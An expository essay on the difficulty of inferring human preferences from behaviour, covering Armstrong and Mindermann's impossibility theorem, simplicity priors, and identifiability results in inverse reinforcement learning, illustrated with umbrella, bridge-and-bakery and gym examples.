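The observer at the clinic made progress because the example came with a short list of possible mistakes. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong asks what an observer could learn without such a list, and starts with an agent so simple that we know everything about it.

The agent, H, can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). Somebody else controls a third button, X. H keeps pressing B(0) until somebody presses X, then keeps pressing B(1) until somebody presses X again, and so on. After a large number of turns, H shuts off.

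H's behaviour fits several accounts of what it wants. H may want to press B(0) as often as possible, with X acting like coercive brain surgery that makes H work against its own end. It may want to press B(1), with X freeing it from a constraint, like a person released from tedious social obligations. Or X may switch which button gives H pleasure, in which case H is perfectly rational throughout. An observer who has H's whole program can predict every press but can't tell which account is right, because the program contains nothing about surgery, obligations or pleasure.

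Some readers of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* replied that H doesn't want anything. One compared it to a retractable pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone clicks the button, and asked what the pen's values were. The same reader suggested that a reward function properly describes an agent that works by predicting the results of its actions and picking the one that scores best. Armstrong answered that many of our unexamined values are like H's, since they shift with influences that may or may not matter to us. The objection is fair about H, but H is only an illustration, and the theorem also covers people who plan.

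### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy $\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The observer would therefore learn nothing by watching her for longer. It still has to find her planner $p$ and her reward function $R$, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

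Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. For example, the woman who takes the stairs might want only to ride in lifts. Everything she does would be consistent with this if her planner turned every want into climbing stairs.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce $\pi$ does so for some reward function. An observer can therefore start with any reward function, or with any planner capable of $\pi$, and find the other to match.

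Nobody thinks that people really have planners that ignore what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial. But it shows that behaviour rules out no reward function at all until the observer assumes something about the planner. The same point holds for an observer who reasons with probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, the observer has to average over planners:

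$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The last term is how likely each planner was before the observer looked at any behaviour. Without it, the sum has no value.

Researchers already knew of two less serious ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour can't reveal whether every reward has been doubled or had the same constant added to it, but this doesn't matter because neither change affects the best course of action. Several reward functions may also fit what a person who always chooses perfectly does in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching her in enough others. Watching someone in more environments may not help if she makes mistakes of an unknown kind, because she may make them there too.

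Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related complaint that inverse reinforcement learning takes facts about what people do and treats them as instructions for what a machine should do. The comparison with Hume is slightly loose, because whether the man in the café wants salt in his coffee is itself a question of fact, at least for a mentalist. Hume's point applies more closely to deciding which of the man's habits a helper should respect and which it should correct.

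### What a helper could lose

Suppose a helper has to act for the woman while every reward function is still possible. If the helper starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, its loss is

$$\text{Loss}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward it can expect by the standard of $R$, and $V_R^{*}(s)$ is the most that any policy could expect. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), about robots whose reward signals may be wrong. For any policy $\pi$,

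$$\max_{R}\, \text{Loss}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi', R}\, \text{Loss}(\pi', R)(s)$$

So whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

To see why, take the reward function $R$ with the widest gap between the best possible total, $M$, and the worst, $m$. Since every reward function is possible, $-R$ is possible too, and the best total under $-R$ is $-m$. If the helper's policy earns $v$ under $R$, it loses $M - v$ if $R$ is correct and $v - m$ if $-R$ is correct. These two losses add up to $M - m$, the largest possible loss, so at least one is half of that or more.

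*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example where this is the best the helper can do. The person wants the helper to be either always in the first of two states or always in the second. The helper's best option is to alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever she wants.

The bound describes the worst case. A helper that thought $R$ a million times likelier than $-R$ would face little risk on average, but it couldn't get those odds from behaviour alone. The bound was also the least original part of the work. In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, one reviewer said the bound took little effort to transfer from Everitt and colleagues' setting and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their argument about simplicity more.

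### Five explanations for an umbrella

A woman takes an umbrella when it is raining and leaves it at home when it is dry. The table gives five pairs of planner and reward function that each produce this policy. The numbers in the first and last rows are illustrative.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Rain, take | Rain, leave | Dry, take | Dry, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay dry and carry little | Highest reward | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
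| Nothing | Follows this policy whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To do whatever she in fact does | Highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not to do whatever she in fact does | Lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| To get soaked and carry things | Lowest reward | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first row describes her as almost anyone would. Her reward is −1 for getting soaked and −0.2 for carrying the umbrella, so the umbrella is worth taking only in the rain.

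Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three explanations *degenerate*. An *indifferent* planner produces her policy from any reward function, including one that is zero everywhere. A *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which here is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. An *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and here she dislikes exactly the things she does. In the last row, which reverses both parts of the first, she would love to get soaked but always picks the action she likes least.

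All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but a helper that perfectly pursued the reward function from one of them would act very differently depending on which it used. With the first, it would hand her the umbrella when it rains, even on mornings when she has misread the sky. With the second, it would have no reason to do anything. With the third, it would copy everything she does, including her errors, because this explanation doesn't count any of her actions as mistakes. With either of the last two, it would take her umbrella away in the rain and make her carry it in the sunshine.

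### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Four of these explanations seem silly, and one might hope that a general preference for simple explanations would rule them out. Such a preference often helps, for example by giving an observer a reason to bet that a customer who has always ordered pistachio won't switch to vanilla at the end of next year. Armstrong at first thought that simplicity might work for planners and rewards too.

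The usual formal measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. An observer who favours simplicity can give each explanation a starting probability that halves with every extra bit of complexity.

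Suppose the shortest program for the woman's whole policy is a million bits long. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function can generate the policy by feeding the reward function to the planner. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, since otherwise the pair and the instruction would together form a shorter program for the policy.

Conversely, the degenerate pairs are easy to build from the policy. The indifferent planner needs only the instruction "ignore the input and run the policy", and the zero reward takes almost no space. For the greedy pair, the planner is a short loop that tries each action and returns the one with the highest reward, while the reward function runs the policy and gives 1 if the action matches. If these additions take another 100 bits or so, each degenerate pair is within about 200 bits of the shortest possible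 pair. Real people's policies may be far longer than a million bits, but the additions stay the same size.

The last row of the table comes from a different trick. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. If we give this planner the negative reward function, the minus signs cancel:

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

So whenever a sensible pair fits, its exact opposite fits too, and describing the opposite takes only a few more symbols.

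A few symbols can matter because each extra bit halves the probability. Ten extra bits would make the opposite pair 1,024 times less likely. But which pair is longer depends on the programming language. If the language has a built-in command for finding a maximum, the explanation that the woman wants to stay dry is probably shorter. If it has one for finding a minimum, as a lot of optimisation software does, the explanation that she wants to get soaked may be shorter. Whether a helper brings her an umbrella shouldn't depend on the choice of language.

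A reader of Armstrong's *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* illustrated this with two chess programs. One looks for the move with the highest score. The other has all its scores negated and looks for the lowest. If the second program runs on a machine that stores plus and minus signs the other way round, the same wires are active in both machines. The reader concluded that the difference exists only in our descriptions. Good and bad experiences might still differ physically in ways that a minus sign doesn't capture, in which case the simplicity of a description would be a poor guide to the simplicity of the person. Armstrong replied that ascribing preferences is always an interpretation, and that simplicity alone isn't enough to choose between these two.

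Which pair is simplest depends on the choice of language. A language that encodes the sensible pair as the single digit 0, for example, makes that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations that turn one pair into another add at most some small number $c$ of bits. They prove that the degenerate pairs are at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, and that any pair and its negative differ in length by at most $c$ bits. How small $c$ must be for a language to count as reasonable is a matter of judgement. But if a language is unreasonable because it has human psychology built in, using it would not show that simplicity can pick out the sensible pair, since the language's designer would have supplied the answer.

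Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent planner still does well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy pair is slower, since it runs the policy once for every action, but a planner that can inspect the reward function's code can take a shortcut. Requiring a short reward function favours a reward of zero, and requiring a short planner favours the greedy one. If the two must be about equally long, a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest can meet the requirement. Rohin Shah, introducing a reprint of Armstrong's essay, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but thinks it suggests that machine-learning researchers' methods for favouring simple models would also fail.

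### The part that is a conjecture

This proves that the degenerate pairs are about as short as any pair can be, but not that the sensible pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give informal arguments for this.

One argument is that human biases are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Calling that a bias is much easier than saying how large it is for a particular person, or why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition has to contain this information for every bias in every situation, while a policy only has to contain what people would pay.

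Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle involving gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the line between wants and mistakes depends on who draws it, then drawing it takes information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for drawing that line.

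These are good reasons to think that the sensible decomposition is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, and the question is which is more complicated. Suppose a brain contains something like a set of ends and some fallible machinery for pursuing them. The shortest program for what a person does might then consist of descriptions of both. The sensible pair would already be inside the program for the policy, and the degenerate pairs, which need extra instructions, would be slightly longer. Physicists could similarly replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no help in physics.

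A NeurIPS reviewer raised a related objection to an earlier draft, which assumed that the facts about a person's biases remain complex even when one knows her policy. The reviewer called this a strong and unjustified assumption, but was convinced by the authors' response. The best argument for the assumption is probably that a sensible pair determines how much worse each of a person's choices is than the best one available, and nobody has found a short program that computes those differences from her policy. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, since such a program could exist without anyone having found it.

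If the conjecture is false, simplicity might eliminate the degenerate pairs, but it would still have trouble with the opposite of the sensible pair.

### Requiring a simple end and a competent planner

A reader discussing Armstrong's essay suggested requiring the reward function to be simple and the planner to be good at achieving it. This would exclude most of the table. Someone who wants nothing has no goal to be good at achieving, and someone who always picks the lowest reward is bad at achieving it. The reward for doing whatever she does isn't simple, because it contains a copy of her whole policy.

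The reader later added that this method tends to pick out simple instrumental goals, such as maximising entropy (roughly, disorder). This could happen with Hume's jogger, who wants money only for the pleasure it buys. Money is much easier to describe than all his pleasures, and he may be better at earning it than at enjoying himself. An observer looking for a simple end that he pursues effectively could easily conclude that he wants money for its own sake, and a helper that acted on this conclusion would keep him working.

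Rewarding competence can also make a disaster look like a goal. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp caught in a sugar-water trap. Under fairly general ways of scoring explanations for accuracy and simplicity, the theory that the wasp wanted to be in the trap scores higher than the obvious explanation that it wanted sugar, because the trap is where it ended up.

Another reader thought that a few ordinary observations would be enough. The reader had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than to stab themselves, and took this as a good reason to discard any reward function that preferred the stabbing. Strictly speaking, the sandwich is no evidence against the theory that the reader wants to be stabbed and always does the opposite of what they want, so rejecting that theory requires assuming that people are not like that. Armstrong was happy to assume it, and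 agreed that any particular reward function is easy to eliminate. But he thought that a great many wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one, and that anyone who adds enough information to exclude them all has in effect written the right one by hand. The reader replied that each test excludes a large class of reward functions at once. Neither could count how many dangerous ones would remain, so it is hard to say who was right.

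People constantly make assumptions like this about one another, which is why they often agree about what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. Programmers can add them to a system without noticing. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong imagines a company that trains a program to detect clickbait, defined roughly as something people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The programmers choose the first examples, label the doubtful cases and decide when the results look right, and at every step they use their own sense of what readers really want. That may work well for readers like the programmers, but it is more likely to go wrong for other readers or on new kinds of posts.

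### What arbitrary ends contribute

In the theorem, every possible assignment of numbers to actions counts as something a person might want, however strange. But part of the problem arises even with ordinary ends, so Lewis's presumption in favour of them would not solve all of it.

Suppose the observer considers only two ordinary ends for the woman with the umbrella, keeping dry and keeping her hands free. If the observer assumes nothing about her planner, the proof of the first theorem still works for each end. She might care only about having her hands free but plan so badly that she picks up an umbrella whenever it rains. An unrestricted planner is therefore enough to make her ends impossible to infer, even if no strange ends are allowed.

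The observer might try to fix this by assuming something about the planner, for example that the agent always picks the action with the highest reward. If her only possible ends are keeping dry and keeping her hands free, she reveals which she has when she takes the umbrella in the rain. But if any end is possible, she might simply want to do whatever she does. Assuming that she is rational then rules nothing out, and no behaviour counts as a mistake. Accepting strange ends removed one of the observer's clues about the man who put salt in his coffee, but here it makes the assumption of perfect rationality useless for finding her ends.

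Arbitrary ends also make the potential loss larger. The proof of the loss bound requires that a reward function and its exact negative both be possible. Suppose the observer knows that the woman wants to stay dry, and is unsure only whether carrying the umbrella bothers her a fifth as much as a soaking or two fifths as much. A helper could then hand her the umbrella whenever it rained and lose nothing in either case, without knowing how she plans. But it could do this because it already knew what she wanted, and it would have learned nothing about her ends from her behaviour.

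Under this theorem, a want that a person has no reason for is no harder to infer than one they have a reason for. A reward function contains numbers and no reasons, so the theorem applies equally to a taste for pistachio, a hatred of pain and a craving for mud. One is easier to infer than another only if the observer assumes that some wants are more likely than others.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

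Recent papers tend to accept the result and ask what can be done about it, but some state it too strongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, write that we cannot infer preferences from behaviour alone, which is true only if "alone" rules out every assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions, plus enough data, would suffice.

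Cross and colleagues' new result concerns an agent that has learned human values almost perfectly. Suppose there are finitely many states of the world, and people give each a value between 0 and 1 but consider none of them perfect. Training ensures that the agent disagrees with them about at most a certain fraction of the states. They prove that if this fraction allows even one error, some value function within this limit is catastrophic, meaning that an agent pursuing it with unlimited power would bring about the worst outcome by human standards.

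Their example is a railway junction with two switches. People value three of its four settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. The proof shows that an observer could remove nearly all the ambiguity about someone's ends and still be left with the part of it that matters most, though it doesn't show that such an error is likely.

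*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes reducing the ambiguity by collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and using it to learn how behaviour relates to reward. For example, if the woman has agreed to get to the fourth floor as fast as she can, an observer can see what mistakes she makes on the way. Somebody still has to supply the known rewards, and the method depends on people making much the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own ends.

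Other researchers study what an agent believes rather than what it wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's behaviour determines its model of the world, and so what the agent might do when its environment changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how much easier this is when the agent's ends are known. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, a hidden variable determines which one works, and the agent is scored on curing the patient. The experimenter sets the hidden variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$ and looks for the value of $\alpha$ at which the agent switches treatments.

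Suppose the agent believes that treatment A cures 90 per cent of patients when the variable is 1 and none otherwise, while treatment B cures 60 per cent when it is 0 and none otherwise. It will switch where the two treatments are equally good:

$$0.9\,\alpha = 0.6\,(1 - \alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = 0.4$$

An experimenter who sees the agent switch from B to A at 0.4 can work out that it thinks A is 1.5 times as effective as B, each in the patients it suits. That inference relies on knowing that the agent wants to cure people. An agent that wanted them to stay ill, and was mistaken about which treatment suits which patients, could switch from B to A at the same point.

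## Inverse reinforcement learning with a known decision rule: when means look like ends

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when the observer knows nothing about the planner, the rule by which a person turns wants into choices. An observer who knows that rule exactly can learn a good deal from her choices, but still can't tell which of the things she pursues are ends and which are only means.

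### The problem Ng and Russell set

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible, largely by trial and error. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but as Rawat and Rust note, it is often unclear what reward would make a robot clean a table properly. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) addresses the reverse problem, in which an observer tries to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer knows the states, the actions, what each action leads to and what the person does, and assumes that the person's actions are the best ones for her reward function.

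Ng and Russell described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good under it. To choose from the set, they looked for the reward function that separates the observed policy most widely from other policies, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. This excludes the zero reward, but it makes a woman who barely prefers the stairs appear to prefer them strongly.

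The woman's occasional departures from the best action help the observer. If she is noisily rational and the observer knows that her reliability $\beta$ is 1, as in the examples below, the observer can work out the gap in total value between any two actions in the same state from how often she takes each. But the observer can't work out how much of the gap comes from the actions themselves and how much from what they lead to, and needs to know this to tell ends from means.

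Cao and colleagues count how many numbers in a reward function the policy leaves undetermined. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward function contains $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state, however long the observer watches.

### The bridge and the bakery

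Those open numbers have a simple interpretation. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The person now gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and a penalty for leaving it. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this never changes which policy is best. Conversely, if two reward functions lead a noisily rational person to make the same choices in a given world, they differ only by a potential when averaged over where each action leads. Kang credits this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to worlds with infinitely many states and actions.

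Suppose a man is standing at his gate, A. He can turn left, cross a bridge, B, and reach a bakery, C, in two steps, or turn right and reach it by a lane in three. He wants only bread, which is worth 4 to him when he arrives, and his discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. An observer gives the bridge a potential of 5 and everywhere else a potential of zero. Stepping onto the bridge then appears to add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the man's reward, and stepping off appears to subtract 5.

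| Route | Value if he wants only bread | Value with the potential added |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (4 − 5) = 3.6 |
| Lane | 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 | 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 |

The penalty for leaving the bridge comes one step after the bonus, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the bonus exactly. The gap between the routes is therefore 0.36 with or without the bonus and penalty, and the man turns left about 59 per cent of the time. Staying on the bridge wouldn't let him keep the bonus either, because each extra step would carry a penalty of 0.5, and if he stayed for ever the discounted penalties would add up to 4.5. Yet anyone reading the learned reward function would think that he wanted to be on the bridge for its own sake.

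The theorem also covers a less contrived mistake than a bonus with a matching charge. A man who cares nothing for bread but gets 0.36 from stepping onto the bridge would turn left exactly as often as the man who wants bread. For him the bridge is the end, and he reaches the bakery only because the path leads there. The observer could tell the two men apart by giving them the option of staying at home. The man who wants bread would do so less than 2 per cent of the time, while the man who likes the bridge would stay at home as often as he took the lane. This test wouldn't reveal the bonus and the charge, because they cancel whatever the man does.

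An arbitrary fondness for the bridge can still affect behaviour. If the man wanted bread and also got a reward of 4.5 from the bridge, with no penalty for leaving it, he would turn left more than 99 times in 100. But with the lane as his only alternative, he would do the same if he didn't care about the bridge and bread was worth 54 to him.

### When the bridge washes away

For many purposes, this ambiguity about the reward function does not matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in practice. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that these reward functions give the same result when used to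 compare policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

An observer making such comparisons can use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. For the man at the gate, the rewards are −0.53 for turning left and −0.89 for turning right, which differ by the correct 0.36. This is much like saying that he wants to do whatever he does. It fails as an account of his ends, but it ranks his possible plans correctly and predicts what he would do if he lost one of his options.

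The trouble starts when an action leads somewhere new. Many methods record a reward for each state and action, without mentioning where the action leads. The observer then has to average the bonus over the places the action might lead to:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Turning left has always led to the bridge, so its learned reward is 4.5. Then a flood destroys the bridge, and turning left leads to a riverbank where the walk ends. For a man who wants only bread, turning left is now worth nothing, while the lane is still worth 3.24. A helper using the learned reward would still value the left turn at 4.5 and send him to the river. If he could walk back to his gate, the helper would send him to the river again, counting another 4.5 each time.

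The error arises because the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ in the formula describe the old world, so the observer's description of what the man wants includes a fact about where the path used to go. Attaching the bonus to the bridge instead of the left turn would have avoided this, but the man's past behaviour gives no reason to do so. Skalse and colleagues show that behaviour puts no limits on the reward for a move that was impossible at the time, such as going from the gate to the muddy bank.

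Economists have worried about this kind of failure since Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when governments change policy. Cao and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to look for the reward people actually face, not just any reward that fits their behaviour.

### Watching in more than one world

The observer can also use the flood to correct the mistake. After it, a noisily rational man who wants only bread will turn left about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 78 per cent for a man who really got 4.5 from turning left.

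Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the observer sees how someone with the same reward function behaves in two worlds, with transition probabilities $p$ and $\tilde p$ and discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$. A wrong reward function survives only if a potential in one world has the same effect as some potential in the other:

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') = \tilde\Phi(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde\Phi(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

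If this can happen only when $\Phi$ or $\tilde\Phi$ is the same in every state, the two policies together determine the reward function, apart from a constant that affects no choices. A different discount factor can be enough to rule out the other reward functions. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, the charge of 5 for leaving the bridge would count for only 2.5 on arrival and would no longer cancel the bonus of 4.5. If the two worlds are very similar, though, small errors in estimating how often people take each action can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

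This method assumes that the person's ends are the same in both worlds. The assumption is reasonable for one man in the weeks before and after a flood, but an arbitrary end can violate it. The customer who wants pistachio until the end of next year and vanilla after that will mislead an observer who assumes the same ends in both years. Comparing discount factors is riskier, because it usually means comparing two people, and there is no particular reason to expect a more patient neighbour to share an arbitrary end. Sometimes the observer will notice the problem because no single reward function fits both records.

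### Assuming something about the ends

An observer who can watch only one world can assume that people care about which state they are in, but not about what they do there or how they arrived. This assumption rules out the bonus and charge, which would make reaching the bakery worth −1 from the bridge and 4 from the lane, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the man likes only the bridge.

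Cao and colleagues work out when this assumption is enough in a world without chance. Two states are linked if a person could reach either in one step from the same place. Behaviour fixes a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when chains of links connect all the states. In the example, the bridge and the start of the lane are linked because the man can reach both from the gate, but nothing links either of them to the bakery. If he could also stand still wherever he was, chains would connect all the states, and he would reveal a fondness for the bridge by lingering on it.

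Adversarial IRL, which trains one program to imitate a person and another to spot the imitation, relies on the same assumption. Kang shows that it recovers the right reward only if the world also has no randomness and is suitably connected, and training ends in an exact balance between the two programs.

Even many ordinary terminal preferences violate the state-only assumption. Someone jogging in the park may like jogging and not care about being in the park, and a pilgrim who wants to walk to a shrine won't be satisfied with arriving by bus. The observer can fix this by including "came on foot" in the description of the state, but only after realising that walking matters to the pilgrim.

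Economists more often use an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward they take as known. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose payoff is part of the model. The observer can calculate the value of each state from how often people take the anchor action and where it leads, and then calculate the reward for every other action. Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because some reward function satisfies it whatever choices a noisily rational person makes.

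That is right if the aim is to describe choices, but the assumed reward may still be false. Suppose the observer uses turning right as the anchor at the gate and carrying on walking as the anchor everywhere else, and sets the reward for each to zero. The learned reward is then 0.36 for turning left and zero for everything else. Because the man gets the bread by carrying on walking, the observer has assumed that the bread is worth nothing to him, and so concludes that he likes the turn towards the bridge. After the flood, this reward function predicts that he will still turn left 59 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 4 per cent. Standing still would be a more sensible anchor if he had that option, but a reward of zero would be wrong if he happened to value standing still for its own sake.

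Newer methods are more flexible about the anchor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* fixes the average reward across the actions in each state, which helps when people rarely take any single anchor action. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to calculate confidence intervals for quantities that depend on a reward fixed in this way. The intervals account for limited data, but not for the possibility that the person's ends violate the assumption used to fix the reward.

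Another option is to assume that ends are simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers people whose rewards may change over time. Someone who moves from one place to another may like the new place or dislike the old one, and if her ends can change at any moment, even more explanations fit. The paper's method picks a reward function that fits her behaviour and changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the end of the record, keeping each reward function for as long as it fits the behaviour before starting a new one. The paper also considers a version in which a few underlying features account for all the rewards.

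The person who wants pistachio on prime-numbered dates and vanilla on all others would change ends 19 times in a 31-day month. The method would still detect this, since it considers only reward functions that fit every choice. It would go wrong if someone's ends had changed but a constant reward function could also explain their behaviour. A general preference for simplicity would not solve the problem of the bridge either. It counts against the bonus and charge, but wanting only bread is about as simple as wanting only to be on the bridge.

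*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. The rule gives statisticians a definite quantity to estimate, but no reason to think that the chosen function matches anyone's actual ends.

### Discounting that changes with time

The results so far assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. Experiments suggest that *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its full value, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of joining a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the results is worth 30. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth

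$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

so joining seems worthwhile. But once someone has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. A *resolute* person exercises anyway, a *naïve* person joins and then goes home, and a *sophisticated* person sees this coming and never joins. Only discounting at a constant rate never leads to such reversals.

Skalse and Abate suppose that the observer has unlimited data and knows both how the person discounts and which of these three types she is. They prove that, in nearly all worlds where every episode eventually ends, the observer still couldn't work out what would be best for her if she discounted at a constant rate, unless the two ways of discounting agree about a delay of one step. In these cases, whatever her true reward function is, another one produces the same behaviour, but a different policy would be best under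 it at the constant rate.

The man at the gate shows how this can happen, even though he discounts at a constant rate. The bonus and charge cancel only at his discount factor of 0.9. A helper that knew he wanted only bread and gave the future full weight would value both routes at 4. If the helper had learned the bonus and charge instead, it would value the bridge route at 4.5 + 4 − 5 = 3.5 and send him down the lane.

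This is a serious limitation, because people who join gyms and don't go are exactly the people who might want help giving the future more weight. The observer also has to decide in advance that impatience belongs to the planner and not to the person's ends, but Parfit's man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away might say that this is what he wants.

### Predicting an agent somewhere new

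Even an observer who knows an agent's ends may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, say a pill and an injection. The observer knows that the system's goal is for patients to recover. The system has learned exactly how well each treatment works on the patients it has seen. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level.

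Two models of the disease fit everything the system has seen. In one, the pill helps 80 per cent of the new patients and the injection helps 20 per cent. In the other, the pill helps 40 per cent and the injection 80 per cent. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned or, therefore, which treatment it will choose. The observer can say only that the system believes the pill's success rate is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than the injection's.

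If the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed but nobody has specified what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out either choice. Watching it in several settings narrows the range of possibilities, but uncertainty about its ends widens it. Suppose the system has its own idea of health, and at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the system's. The range then runs from 64 points lower to 82 points higher. If the observer can't assume any connection between the two ideas of health, they can't learn anything from the behaviour about what the system will choose.

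A person's beliefs cause the same trouble. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if an observer leaves relevant facts out of the description of the state, the learned reward can reflect the person's beliefs. If the man at the gate hasn't heard about the flood, he will keep turning left 59 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the man knows about it will conclude that visiting the muddy bank is worth 3.6 to him, nearly as much as the bread.

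## Learning a person's mistakes and ends together

An observer who suspects that the man at the gate hasn't heard about the flood can infer his beliefs along with his ends. The observer can also infer his impatience, or any other source of error that can be described in advance, by looking for the combination of ends and errors that best explains what he did. A list of possible errors rules out most of the planners that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, so the observer can make progress, but the conclusions may be wrong if the list omits or misdescribes the man's errors.

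### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allow for two kinds of error. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. They may have false beliefs about which places are open, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, as people do when they join a gym and then don't go.

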